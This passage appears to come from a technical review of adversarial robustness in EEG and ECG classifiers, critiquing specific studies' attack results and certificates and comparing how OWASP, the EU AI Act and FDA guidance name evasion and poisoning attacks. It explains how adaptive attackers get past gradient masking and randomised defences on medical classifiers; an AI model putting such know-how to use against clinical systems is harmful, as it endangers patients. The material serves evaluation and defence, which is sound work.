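The software applies noise and equipment changes to the recording before the detector's preprocessing, in microvolts, but applies FGSM and PGD changes after it, in normalised units. The severity curves for noise and attacks therefore have different horizontal axes, so a reader can't use them to tell whether noise or an attack of the same size does more harm.

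### Rankings that reverse

Only a comparison of several models can show whether the one that copes best with noise also copes best with lost channels. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) compared EEGNet, the small network that Zhang and Wu attacked in 2019, with several EEG foundation models, which are networks trained on large amounts of unlabelled EEG and then adapted to a particular task. The tasks included recognising imagined movements, P300 responses and seizures.

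All the models were trained on clean recordings, with disturbances added only in testing. The comparison excluded one foundation model that learned almost nothing on most tasks, and two sleep datasets that had too few channels for the lost-channel tests. It covered the remaining five foundation models and EEGNet on eight datasets.

The models ranked differently under white noise than when channels were missing. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 dB, where white noise has about three times the power of the signal, BrainOmni lost 6.3 percentage points of accuracy on average, while the other models lost between 11.9 and 20.1. But when the researchers set each channel to zero with a probability of one half, BrainOmni lost the most, 12.8 points. REVE lost the least, 6.8 points, perhaps because its developers had masked channels during pretraining.

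The result also depended on how the test handled lost channels. Four of the models can accept a recording with fewer channels, so the researchers could remove the lost channels instead of filling them with zeros. With the channels removed, BrainOmni's performance fell by 2.4 points instead of 12.8, and another model's fell by 4.8 instead of 11.9. The zeros had caused most of the drop in both models, which apparently treated them as data. Širca and colleagues conclude that studies of lost channels can't be compared unless they report which method they used.

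BrainOmni's lead under noise may come partly from its preprocessing, which keeps frequencies from 0.1 to 96 Hz, while the recordings for the other models stop at 45 Hz. If the researchers scaled the noise after filtering it, about half of BrainOmni's white noise lay above 45 Hz, where it may have little effect. Preprocessing is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because pink noise, which is weaker at high frequencies, gave a similar pattern.

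The researchers drew only one random set of lost channels for each dataset and probability, so a higher probability did not always mean more lost channels. In the seizure dataset, the draws for 30% and 50% happened to pick the same seven of 19 channels, so those two points on the curve are the same test.

Širca and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their rankings cover only disturbances that no attacker chose. There is little reason to expect the same rankings under attack, because a model that tolerates random noise can still fail under a change of the same size chosen to cause an error.

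### An accuracy of 99.97% under attack

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, June 2026), by contrast, covers only attacks. Chowdhury and Hossain built a small convolutional network that reads EEG as spectrograms, images that show how the strength of each frequency changes over time. In one of their two datasets, nine people imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The paper reports an average accuracy of 99.97% under FGSM.

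That figure is an average over three budgets. Accuracy was 100.00% when FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.1, 99.99% at 0.3 and 99.94% at 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered images was 88.21%. The same table also lists an accuracy of 73.02% "after attack" but doesn't give the budget.

An attack should not raise accuracy by almost 12 points. An attacker can always leave the inputs unchanged, so accuracy against the best attack cannot exceed accuracy on the unaltered inputs. The accuracy of a second network in the comparison rose even more, from 47.66% on unaltered images to 99.44% at a budget of 0.1.

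One possible explanation is that FGSM's changes revealed the correct label. FGSM computes each change from that label, so the pattern of the change can carry information about it, and a network trained on such images can learn to use that information. The paper shows separate results for a "robust model", which suggests that some networks were trained on attacked images, although Chowdhury and Hossain list adversarial training as future work.

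The 99.94% can't be accuracy against a capable attacker. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label. If the four classes are equally common, true robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most about 25% for any network.

Chowdhury and Hossain describe PGD as one of their attacks but report results only for FGSM. They leave black-box attacks and attacks computed on another network to future work. The results support only the claim that one step of FGSM, applied to the spectrogram's pixels, rarely made the tested network give a wrong label. They don't show that other attacks would fail, or that anyone could produce the altered images by changing an EEG. An attacker at the electrodes changes voltages, and the conversion to a spectrogram limits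 which images those voltages can produce.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

A gradient attack can also fail because the defence masks the gradient. Suppose a developer rounds each sample of an ECG to the nearest 0.05 mV before the network receives it. A very small change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the original sample is zero almost everywhere. FGSM multiplies its budget by the sign of the gradient, which is zero when the gradient is zero, so the attack returns the original recording and the classifier's accuracy under attack equals its ordinary accuracy.

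The network behind the rounding step is as vulnerable as before, so it is still open to adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows about the step can compute the gradient as if it weren't there and make changes large enough to survive the rounding. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can adapt by averaging the gradient over many random draws, much as ECGadv averages over random shifts in time. An adaptive attacker without access to gradients could use a label-only search like the one by Lam and colleagues.

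Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on missing, misleading or random gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but this was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they chose, even though most of the developers had already tried such attacks. No single attack worked against every defence, so they had to work out what each one depended on and target that.

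Gradients may be hidden if PGD does less damage than FGSM, or if a white-box attack does less damage than a black-box one. Another warning sign is accuracy that does not fall towards zero as the budget grows, since an attacker with no limit can replace the input entirely. The 99.94% accuracy at half the full pixel range fits this pattern, and the cause could be either hidden gradients or information about the label in the attacked images.

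### Two ECG defences and the attacks they faced

Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, used an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. Networks that learn the same task often make the same mistakes, and an ensemble helps little when they do. Wiedeman and Wang therefore added a training penalty, which they called decorrelation, whenever one network's internal features could predict another's. In some versions, they also gave different frequency bands of the ECG to different networks.

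The ensemble was designed partly so that its networks would disagree when an input had been altered, allowing it to report low confidence and pass the recording to a clinician. The tests used the KardiaMobile recordings with PGD and the smooth attack from Han and colleagues, both adapted to target every network in the ensemble. The last column of the table gives the share of recordings on which the ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds for "certain".

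| Ensemble | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD, budget 10 | Accuracy, PGD, budget 50 | Accuracy, smooth attack, budget 50 | Right and certain or wrong and uncertain, PGD, budget 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 17.5% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 68.2% | 15.1% | 12.1% | 44.2% |
| Decorrelated, with separate frequency bands | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 67.7% |
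| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 76.8% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 56.3% |

Even an ordinary ensemble did fairly well at a budget of 10. Wiedeman and Wang compare its 33.18% error rate with the 74% success rate from Han and colleagues, but the two rates have different denominators, and the error rate includes recordings that the ensemble misclassified without any attack. The 33.18% also matches Wiedeman and Wang's result for PGD, not for the smooth attack that Han and colleagues used. Under the smooth attack, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 83.82% to 68.93%. If the attack corrected no existing errors, it succeeded on about 18% of the recordings that the ensemble had classified correctly.

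At a budget of 50, decorrelation with separate frequency bands got almost every label wrong, but its uncertainty score was the best at flagging those errors. This would be useful in a clinic only if the attacker ignored the score. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that makes all the networks agree on a wrong label, leaving the ensemble wrong but confident. The reported results include no attack of this kind, so the 67.7% applies to an attacker who doesn't know or care that the system measures uncertainty.

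Adversarial training kept far more labels correct, but its cost depended on the data. Goodfellow's calculation from the last section gives the share of inputs that must come from attackers before a defence reduces the total number of errors. On the KardiaMobile recordings, adversarial training cost 0.47 points on unaltered inputs and gained 50.5 under PGD at a budget of 50, so the threshold is about 0.9%. On a second dataset of 12-lead ECGs, it cost 21.9 points and gained only 7.4 under the weakest PGD attack, which puts the threshold at about 75%. (The 12-lead results for the adversarially trained ensemble are identical for PGD and the smooth attack to the last decimal, which may be a copying error.)

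#### A Lipschitz constraint on the last stage

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, tried to limit how far a small change could move the output. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. They built the last stage of their network from units that compute

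u = (largest difference between any feature and its stored weight) + constant.

If no feature changes by more than e, the largest difference can't change by more than e either. Each unit is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm, and so is any stack of them.

This limit applies only to the last stage, not to the ordinary convolutional network that first turns the ECG into features. If a change of 0.01 in the ECG moves a feature by 5, the last stage can pass on the full 5. The limit therefore gives no guarantee about changes to the ECG itself, and the evidence for the defence has to come from attack tests.

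The researchers also used adversarial training, and report robust scores under PGD of 91.03% for single heartbeats and 83.01% for 12-lead recordings. These are not robust accuracies. Each score is

clean accuracy × average accuracy over a range of budgets.

A clean accuracy of 97% and an average of 94% under attack would give a score of about 91%, but so would other combinations. The accuracy at any one budget can't be determined from the score. For the 12-lead recordings, five of the eight budgets were 0.01 or less, and the largest was 0.1. A simple average over the eight would mostly reflect very small changes, whereas the area under a curve would give more weight to the large ones.

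PGD ran for 100 steps here, which makes it a far better test than one step of FGSM. But two parts of the network could still mask the gradient. Each unit in the last stage passes the gradient back through only the feature with the largest difference. Earlier in the network, an auxiliary classifier picks a label that determines which channels are suppressed, and a choice between labels has no useful gradient. This doesn't show that the defence is weak, but a convincing evaluation would include an attack that replaces both steps with smooth approximations, and a label-only search that needs no gradient.

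### Turning noise into a certificate

Randomised smoothing avoids this contest between attackers and defenders because its guarantee doesn't depend on any particular attack. It builds a new classifier, g, from an ordinary classifier, f. To label a recording x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample, runs f on the result, repeats both steps many times and returns the most common label.

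Suppose f outputs "fibrillation" for a share p of all possible noisy copies of the recording x, with p greater than one half. If an attacker shifts x, the noisy copies shift with it. g's label can change only when the share of "fibrillation" outputs falls to one half.

That happens fastest when f has a flat decision boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. Let r be the distance from x to such a boundary. Noise in that one direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the share of copies on the "fibrillation" side is

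p = Φ(r / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. When the recording reaches the boundary, half of its copies lie on each side. A boundary of any other shape with the same p lets the share fall no faster, so the label of g can't change within the distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

This is the certified radius. It is an L2 distance and holds whatever the attacker knows.

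Take a ten-second ECG with 300 samples per second, standardised so that its samples have a standard deviation of 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. Spread evenly over 3,000 samples, that is

0.58 / √3,000 ≈ 0.011

standard deviations per sample, or about 1% of the signal's amplitude. As a signal-to-perturbation ratio, it is about 39.5 dB. The attacker could also spend the whole budget on one sample and move it by 0.58.

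This is a small change compared with those in the attacks described earlier. In the P300 speller attack, the ratio was 25.9 dB for one of the two people. A change of that relative size over 3,000 samples has an L2 norm of about 2.8, nearly five times the certified radius. To certify f against it with p still at 0.99, σ would have to be about 1.2. The noise would then be stronger than the signal, and f would still have to give the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies. The seizure detector in *RobustSeiz* lost more than a third of its detections when the noise was only as strong as the signal. Developers can make f more tolerant by training it on noisy copies, but training cannot recover information that heavy noise destroys.

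The typical L2 norm of random noise grows with √n, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a norm of about 13.7 over 3,000 samples. This is some 24 times the certified radius, which is much smaller because the certificate must hold even in the worst direction.

Nobody can test all possible noisy copies, so p is an estimate and the certificate holds with a stated confidence. If every copy in a sample gets the same label, 688 copies are enough to conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. With 100 copies, the lower limit on p is about 0.93 and the radius shrinks to about 0.38. Each diagnosis therefore requires hundreds of runs of the network.

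The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a recording that g misclassifies can also have a large certified radius. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius is at least a stated distance. The certificate also doesn't cover changes that are large in L2, even harmless ones. For example, shifting an ECG sideways by a few samples can exceed a radius of 0.58 because the voltage changes steeply at each heartbeat.

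### A certificate that cannot fail

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) reports that EEG classifiers passed a robustness certificate while their accuracy collapsed under attack. These results don't conflict, because the certificate did not guarantee that the predicted label would stay the same.

The July 2026 paper uses the nine-person imagined-movement dataset that Chowdhury and Hossain used. Its certificate is a Lipschitz bound for a whole network. If m(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the four movements, then for any change d of size at most e,

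‖m(x + d) − m(x)‖ ≤ L · e.

Bindra found an upper limit for L by multiplying limits for the separate layers, and then checked that the scores moved no further than L · e. The scores stayed within this bound for all nine people and every budget. But every network must satisfy the inequality if L is a correct upper limit, so the check can reveal a mistake in computing L but can't distinguish a robust network from a fragile one.

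A guarantee about the label also needs the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. Suppose that the network gives "left hand" a score of 3 and the next movement a score of 1. If the whole list of scores moves by a distance s, the gap can shrink by at most √2 · s, when one score falls and the other rises by equal amounts. The label is therefore safe if

margin > √2 · L · e.

With a margin of 2 and a budget of 0.05, L, the upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change, must be below about 28 to certify the prediction. Five layers that can each double a change give a limit of 32, which is too high, even if the network as a whole never amplifies a change that much.

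Bindra also computed this stricter test, and no trial passed at any budget above zero. Since no labels were certified, no certificate of the label could have failed. Bindra acknowledges this, calling the result "a gap, not a contradiction", and accepts that a tighter estimate of L might certify some trials. The paper's broader claim that the gap holds across three kinds of classifier is too strong, because two of the three were classical pipelines for which Bindra computed no certificate. Those two provide evidence only about attacks.

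#### The attacks and the noise

The attack results are more informative. PGD ran for 40 steps from two starting points. EEGNet's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 33.7% at a budget of 0.25 and to about 3% at 1.0; chance accuracy is 25%. The first drop is 25.7 percentage points, or 43% of the original accuracy, although the abstract gives it as 25.7%. At 0.25, the two classical pipelines lost 24.4 and 33.5 points, so the simpler methods were not consistently more robust than EEGNet.

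Bindra also tested EEGNet with disturbances that might occur in ordinary use. Gaussian noise lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points at a severity of 0.10, 16.2 at 0.25 and 30.9 at 0.50. Losing channels at a severity of 0.50 lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, while shifting the signal by 32 samples lowered it by only 1.7. According to the paper, the worst of these losses are comparable with those under PGD.

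The comparison depends on the norm that limits PGD, which the paper doesn't state. A four-second trial with 22 channels and 250 samples per second contains 22,000 numbers. If 0.25 is an L-infinity limit, PGD could change every number by a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as the noise at the same severity. If it is an L2 limit, the noise was about 150 times larger than the PGD change. The L2 reading fits the √n argument much better. It would also mean that EEGNet lost nearly half its accuracy to changes averaging less than 0.2% of the signal's amplitude.

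Bindra applied the ordinary disturbances after preprocessing and standardising each trial, and describes them as tests of the model's input rather than simulations of a device. Real noise enters before these steps, so a loss of 30 points in this test does not predict the loss for a headset with noisy electrodes.

Certificates have the same limitation, but sometimes one can be traced back to the sensor. If the filters never amplify any frequency, they can't increase the L2 norm of a change made at the electrodes. If the software then divides every recording by the same constant, say 0.2 mV, the radius of 0.58 from the ECG example corresponds to about 0.12 mV at the electrodes, or 2 microvolts per sample when spread evenly. That is a fifth of the 10-microvolt limit that Jia and Liao attribute to the attack by Han and colleagues. If the software instead divides each recording by its own standard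 deviation, an added change also alters the divisor, and the proof has to account for that.

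## How standards and regulators name these attacks

A manufacturer that has tested a classifier has to describe the results to regulators and buyers, but the official documents don't use the same terms. For example, an attacker might add a small, smooth change to a stored ECG recording, like the one Han and colleagues computed. A cardiologist still sees atrial fibrillation, but the classifier, whose weights are fixed, returns "normal". NIST classifies this as evasion in its taxonomy.

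### OWASP and the word "adversarial"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a largely volunteer community, publishes free advice on software security, including the *Machine Learning Security Top 10*. In draft version 0.3, the altered ECG falls under entry ML01:2023, "Input Manipulation Attack". OWASP calls this an umbrella term that includes adversarial attacks, in which an attacker deliberately alters input data to mislead the model.

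Entry ML01:2023 in the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 used to be called "Adversarial Attack". In a review posted on Slack in February 2023, Rob van der Veer, whom version 0.3 lists as a lead author, pointed out that the literature uses "adversarial" for input manipulation, data poisoning and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. He suggested "input manipulation" to avoid the confusion. The user shsingh copied the review into *fix*, an issue on the project's GitHub page. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023), published that August, still used the old name, so anyone citing the code should also give the version.

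The new name is clearer than the definition under it. OWASP describes an adversarial attack as any deliberate alteration of the input that misleads the model, which is already about as broad as the umbrella, and names nothing else that belongs there. The examples are more helpful. In one, small computed changes make a classifier label a cat as a dog. In the other, an attacker gets past a network intrusion detector by going through a proxy server or encrypting the traffic. Nobody would call a proxy server a small perturbation, so ML01 must also cover large, improvised changes, such as an ECG with half its trace blanked out. (The entry's risk scores are less useful. OWASP rates the attack as easy to exploit and also as technically difficult, and warns that the scores are only a sample.)

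OWASP has a separate entry, ML09, "Output Integrity Attack", for an attacker who leaves the ECG unchanged and alters the classifier's output before it reaches the clinician. OWASP's example is the modification of patient health records.

Van der Veer also asked whether the list needed an entry for "model evasion", which he took to mean black-box input manipulation. Version 0.3 has no such entry. In May 2024, *Threats through use*, from another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, defined evasion more broadly as fooling a model with input designed to make it behave in an unwanted way, whatever the attacker knows. The Exchange treats small perturbations as one category of evasion and uses "adversarial example" only for the inputs they produce. Under these definitions, the subtly altered ECG and the half-blanked one both count as evasion, but only the first is an adversarial example.

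The same chapter lists gradient masking as one way to improve robustness but notes that it has limits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that adaptive attacks can bypass it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a binding regulation. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, a group that generally includes AI in medical devices that an independent body has to assess before sale. In the text that the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, paragraph 5 names these attacks:

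- **Data poisoning** is an attempt to manipulate the training data set.
- **Model poisoning** is an attempt to manipulate pre-trained components used in training.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion** are "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The paragraph also lists confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Under the Act, the altered ECG is an adversarial example or model evasion. The Act gives the two terms a single definition, and the Commission's summary uses only "adversarial examples", so they are probably meant to be interchangeable. Neither term requires the change to be small, so the half-blanked ECG is also an adversarial example under the Act if someone designed it to cause a mistake, although the AI Exchange would not call it one.

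The Act's requirements are less specific than its vocabulary. The manufacturer's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. The article doesn't specify an attack to test, a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack, and it leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Because the measures include detection, a digital signature that exposes an edited file could be as relevant as a more robust classifier.

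Paragraph 5 also requires high-risk systems, more broadly, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This could cover an intruder who replaces a patient's ECG with a healthy person's. The substituted ECG isn't an adversarial example, even under the Act's broad definition, because the classifier labels it correctly.

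A dermatologist who alters a photograph to get a procedure approved is harder to classify, because the dermatologist is authorised to submit photographs. The sentence about adversarial examples doesn't mention authorisation, but a regulator might read it in light of the broader duty. This ambiguity is awkward because doctors with a financial motive are among the more likely attackers.

Unintentional noise comes under paragraph 4, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes, and says either can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. Paragraph 4 therefore covers a lost electrode, while paragraph 5 covers a computed perturbation, even if both cause the classifier to miss the same patient's fibrillation.

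These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A law known as the Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission's original proposal assigned the later date to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. August 2028 is therefore the more likely date for an ECG classifier, but a manufacturer should confirm it in the amended Act.

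### The FDA's January 2025 draft

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act imposes binding cybersecurity duties on makers of "cyber devices" (roughly, devices whose software can connect to the internet). The names for attacks on AI models come from non-binding guidance, mainly *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends what manufacturers should include when they apply to sell an AI device. The FDA issued it as a draft on 7 January 2025, and in July 2026 its website still marked it "Not for implementation".

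The FDA gives seven examples of AI risks that a cyberattack could affect: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Altering the ECG is model evasion, in which attackers "intentionally craft or modify input samples to deceive models". This definition doesn't require the change to be small, and because it includes crafted inputs, it also covers a waveform generated from scratch.

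The other entries in the FDA draft overlap with evasion. Data poisoning is described as deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data, without specifying training data. That wording also covers an altered ECG sent to a trained classifier or a false glucose reading sent to an insulin app. The FDA presumably didn't intend this, because it lists evasion separately, but a manufacturer that follows the wording could assess an attack on live inputs as poisoning.

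Performance drift can also result from an attacker who slightly shifts the input data over time. The FDA's term "performance drift" covers both repeated evasion of a frozen model and test-time poisoning of one that keeps learning. The FDA lists backdoors under model bias, as a way to trigger biased behaviour later. That category doesn't fit the ECG backdoor built by Chang and colleagues well, because it wasn't aimed at any particular group of patients.

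#### What the draft asks manufacturers to test

The FDA suggests countering evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that the data fit expected patterns. It also asks manufacturers to explain how they handle the loss of accuracy that adversarial training can cause. The checks might catch an ECG that is half blank, but they would probably miss a smooth change that cardiologists attribute to instrument noise.

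The draft names fuzz testing and penetration testing as a minimum. Fuzz testing feeds malformed inputs to the software, such as an ECG file with a missing header, to see whether it fails. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the system. The altered ECG is a well-formed file, so fuzz testing would not reveal the problem. Penetration testers might show that an intruder could edit the recording but not measure how the classifier responds. A manufacturer could therefore run both tests and still not know the classifier's robust accuracy. The draft does, however, ask for an explanation of why the testing suits the model's risks, which would be hard to give convincingly for evasion without an attack test.

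### Other FDA guidance, AAMI CR515 and generative AI

The January 2025 draft refers manufacturers to a 2023 guidance document for general cybersecurity advice. The FDA has since replaced that document twice, in June 2025 and February 2026. Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes Final Cybersecurity Guidance To Replace Final Cybersecurity Guidance* covers the first replacement. The 2023 guidance set security objectives such as authenticity (which includes integrity), availability and confidentiality. In those terms, the altered ECG is a loss of integrity whether or not the classifier mislabels it.

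Blue Goat Cyber, a security vendor, reports that the February 2026 guidance recommends a secure development framework but permits other suitable approaches. The vendor attributes the seven AI threats to the January 2025 draft, which remains the safer document to cite for "model evasion". A manufacturer should check that the February 2026 guidance mentions altered model inputs before citing it for them. Secondary accounts can also add terms. Another Blue Goat Cyber guide lists prompt injection, which is not one of the draft's seven examples, among the threats that a submission should address.

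The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body, has published a report called CR515:2025, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The FDA recognised it in March 2026, which means manufacturers can use it to support an application, but following it remains voluntary.

Voluntary and draft documents can still affect what questions a manufacturer has to answer. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices since the draft and the AAMI report. Some of the questions concerned products with no internet connection and only a USB port. The topics it gives as examples are data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. Evasion isn't among them, though such a short list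 is weak evidence about what the FDA asks overall.

#### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 to collect comments. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it has even less legal weight than a draft. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the paper rates risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. On that scale, a wrong ECG report is equally serious whether an attacker or ordinary noise caused it.

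The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) quotes the FDA's device centre as warning that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing on a representative sample to be practical. This is the passage most relevant to altered inputs, but it is about evaluation in general, not attackers.

Biomedical classifiers, like generative AI, can have a large input range. A 30-second KardiaMobile file has 9,000 samples of 16 bits each, which allows up to 2^144,000 different files. Testers can still estimate a classifier's ordinary accuracy from a few thousand recordings, because patients' ECGs occupy a tiny part of that range. An attacker can search the rest of the range, which a representative sample leaves out.

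The attack may also go by a different name if the device uses a generative model. The AI Exchange notes that people usually call a deceptive prompt "direct prompt injection" rather than evasion, although it is also an input designed to fool a model.

### The terms side by side

| Document and status | Term | Stage | Attacker's intent | Must the change be small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10, voluntary, draft | Input manipulation attack | Use, judging by the examples | Mislead the model | No |
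| OWASP Top 10, voluntary, draft | Data poisoning attack | Training | Make the model behave undesirably | No |
| OWASP AI Exchange, voluntary | Evasion | Use | Cause unwanted behaviour | No |
| OWASP AI Exchange, voluntary | Adversarial example | Use | Cause a wrong output | Yes |
| EU AI Act, binding law | Data poisoning | Training | Manipulate the training data | No |
| EU AI Act, binding law | Model poisoning | Training | Manipulate pre-trained components | No |
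| EU AI Act, binding law | Adversarial example or model evasion | Not stated | Cause the model to make a mistake | No |
| FDA draft, non-binding | Data poisoning | Not stated | Inject false or altered data | No |
| FDA draft, non-binding | Model evasion | Not stated | Cause a wrong classification | No |
| FDA draft, non-binding | Performance drift | Use, in the input example | Degrade the model's predictions | Only in the example, which has slight shifts |

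"Adversarial example" is the term most likely to mislead. Suppose a manufacturer tests an ECG classifier only against changes of up to 10 microvolts and then states that it resists adversarial examples. This claim roughly matches the testing under the AI Exchange's definition, but under the Act's definition it covers any input designed to cause a mistake, including a half-blanked trace, which the manufacturer did not test.

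"Model poisoning" is also ambiguous. An employee who edits the weights of a finished ECG classifier has poisoned the model in Chang and colleagues' sense. The Act's definition covers only components used in training, so it applies here only if someone trains the edited model further. The Act may still cover the case as a "model flaw" or through the broader duty to resist unauthorised third parties.

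### One test under two headings

A manufacturer that sells the same classifier in Europe and the United States can run one set of tests but will have to categorize the results differently for each market. Results from a PGD test are the easiest to categorize. Under Article 15(5) of the AI Act, they are evidence about adversarial examples or model evasion. In an FDA application, they belong under model evasion in the "Cybersecurity/Interoperability" part, along with an account of any accuracy lost to adversarial training.

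Regulators treat noise tests separately from attack tests. The Act treats resistance to ordinary noise as robustness under paragraph 4, and the FDA draft has separate sections for performance validation and for monitoring a device after sale. *RobustSeiz* produces noise and attack results in one run, so a manufacturer using it would have to divide them between two parts of its application.

A backdoor test needs different descriptions for the two regulators. Under the Act, the mislabelled trials that trained the EEG classifier to respond to pulses are data poisoning, and a later trial containing the pulses is an input designed to cause a mistake. For the FDA, the training trials are also data poisoning, but the draft mentions backdoors only under model bias, so a reviewer might look for the result there. The manufacturer could reasonably report the test under both headings if it makes clear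 that both entries describe the same experiment.

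## How to state a robustness claim

Putting a result under the right regulatory heading doesn't tell a reader what the test involved. Research papers have the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe results on defences as "routinely incomparable", because researchers use different assumptions and methods.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a robustness claim is often either trivially easy or impossible to disprove. For example, "This ECG classifier is robust" is trivially easy to disprove if it covers every possible input, since an attacker could replace the whole recording. It is impossible to disprove if the manufacturer can answer each successful attack by saying the claim referred to a different kind of attack.

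Carlini and colleagues expect attackers, too, to keep to the terms of the claim. If a developer claims robustness to changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, a successful attack under a different norm is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

### The form of a complete claim

A complete claim can follow this form:

> [Model and version] correctly labelled [result, with denominator and uncertainty] in [population and data split] when an attacker with [knowledge] who wanted [goal] changed the signal at [point of insertion] by at most [budget, with measure and unit], using [attack and effort].

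It can run to several sentences. Here it is for an invented classifier:

> ECG classifier A, version 2.1, correctly labelled 234 of 1,000 recordings under attack (23.4%, 95% interval 21% to 26%) and 900 of 1,000 without attack. Each recording came from a different adult, at one of two clinics that supplied no training data. The attacker knew the whole system, aimed for any wrong label, and changed each sample of the stored file by at most 10 microvolts before normalisation. The attack was PGD with 200 steps and 10 random starts per recording, and it counted as successful if any start produced a wrong label.

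The result is poor, but a reader can tell what it covers and another laboratory could try to repeat it.

### The model and the patients

Without the version number of the tested model, readers cannot tell whether the result applies to the product on sale. Retraining the same architecture gives different weights, and a software update may change its input filters. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the exact model they evaluated, along with the code. A manufacturer that does not want to publish its weights can still identify them by version number. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists mismatched models, unverified attack software and unequal computing budgets among the flaws that can make robustness claims misleading.

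The data split determines which patients the result applies to. If recordings from one patient appear in both the training and the test data, the classifier may rely partly on features specific to that patient, and its accuracy will be higher than it would be on new patients. Mohammadi and Zarei's seizure-detection software is meant for detectors trained without data from the test patients. Bindra trained each EEG classifier on one session and tested it on another from the same person. That suits a brain-computer interface that each user calibrates before use, but it gives little evidence about new users who skip calibration.

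### The attacker's access, knowledge and goal

The point of insertion matters because filters and normalisation can remove or rescale a change. The claim about classifier A covers edits to the stored file but not interference at the electrodes, which may be much larger than 10 microvolts.

If a robustness claim doesn't state what the attacker knows, readers may assume the defence was tested against the strongest attacker when it may have been tested only against a weak one. Robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but the reverse doesn't hold. They accept that a defence may depend on a small secret if the developer can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out from queries. Fresh random noise for each recording can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker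 can find the vector by comparing the observed output with the expected one, then subtract it.

If a robustness claim omits the attacker's goal, a reader can't tell whether the attack caused missed diseases or false alarms. The goal also affects how the tester should search for adversarial inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, even though causing any wrong label should in theory be easier than causing a particular one. For an ECG classifier with four labels, targeting each wrong label takes three searches per recording.

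### From standardised units to microvolts

Many networks receive standardised samples,

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the voltage, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. If μ and σ stay fixed, a change of e in z corresponds to a change of e · σ in the voltage. The attack budgets that Mohammadi and Zarei used are in these units, so a reader needs σ to know how large the changes were. The table converts some budgets for two assumed EEG recordings. Its last column gives the lowest possible signal-to-perturbation ratio, 20 · log₁₀(1/e), which occurs when the attacker moves every sample by the full budget.

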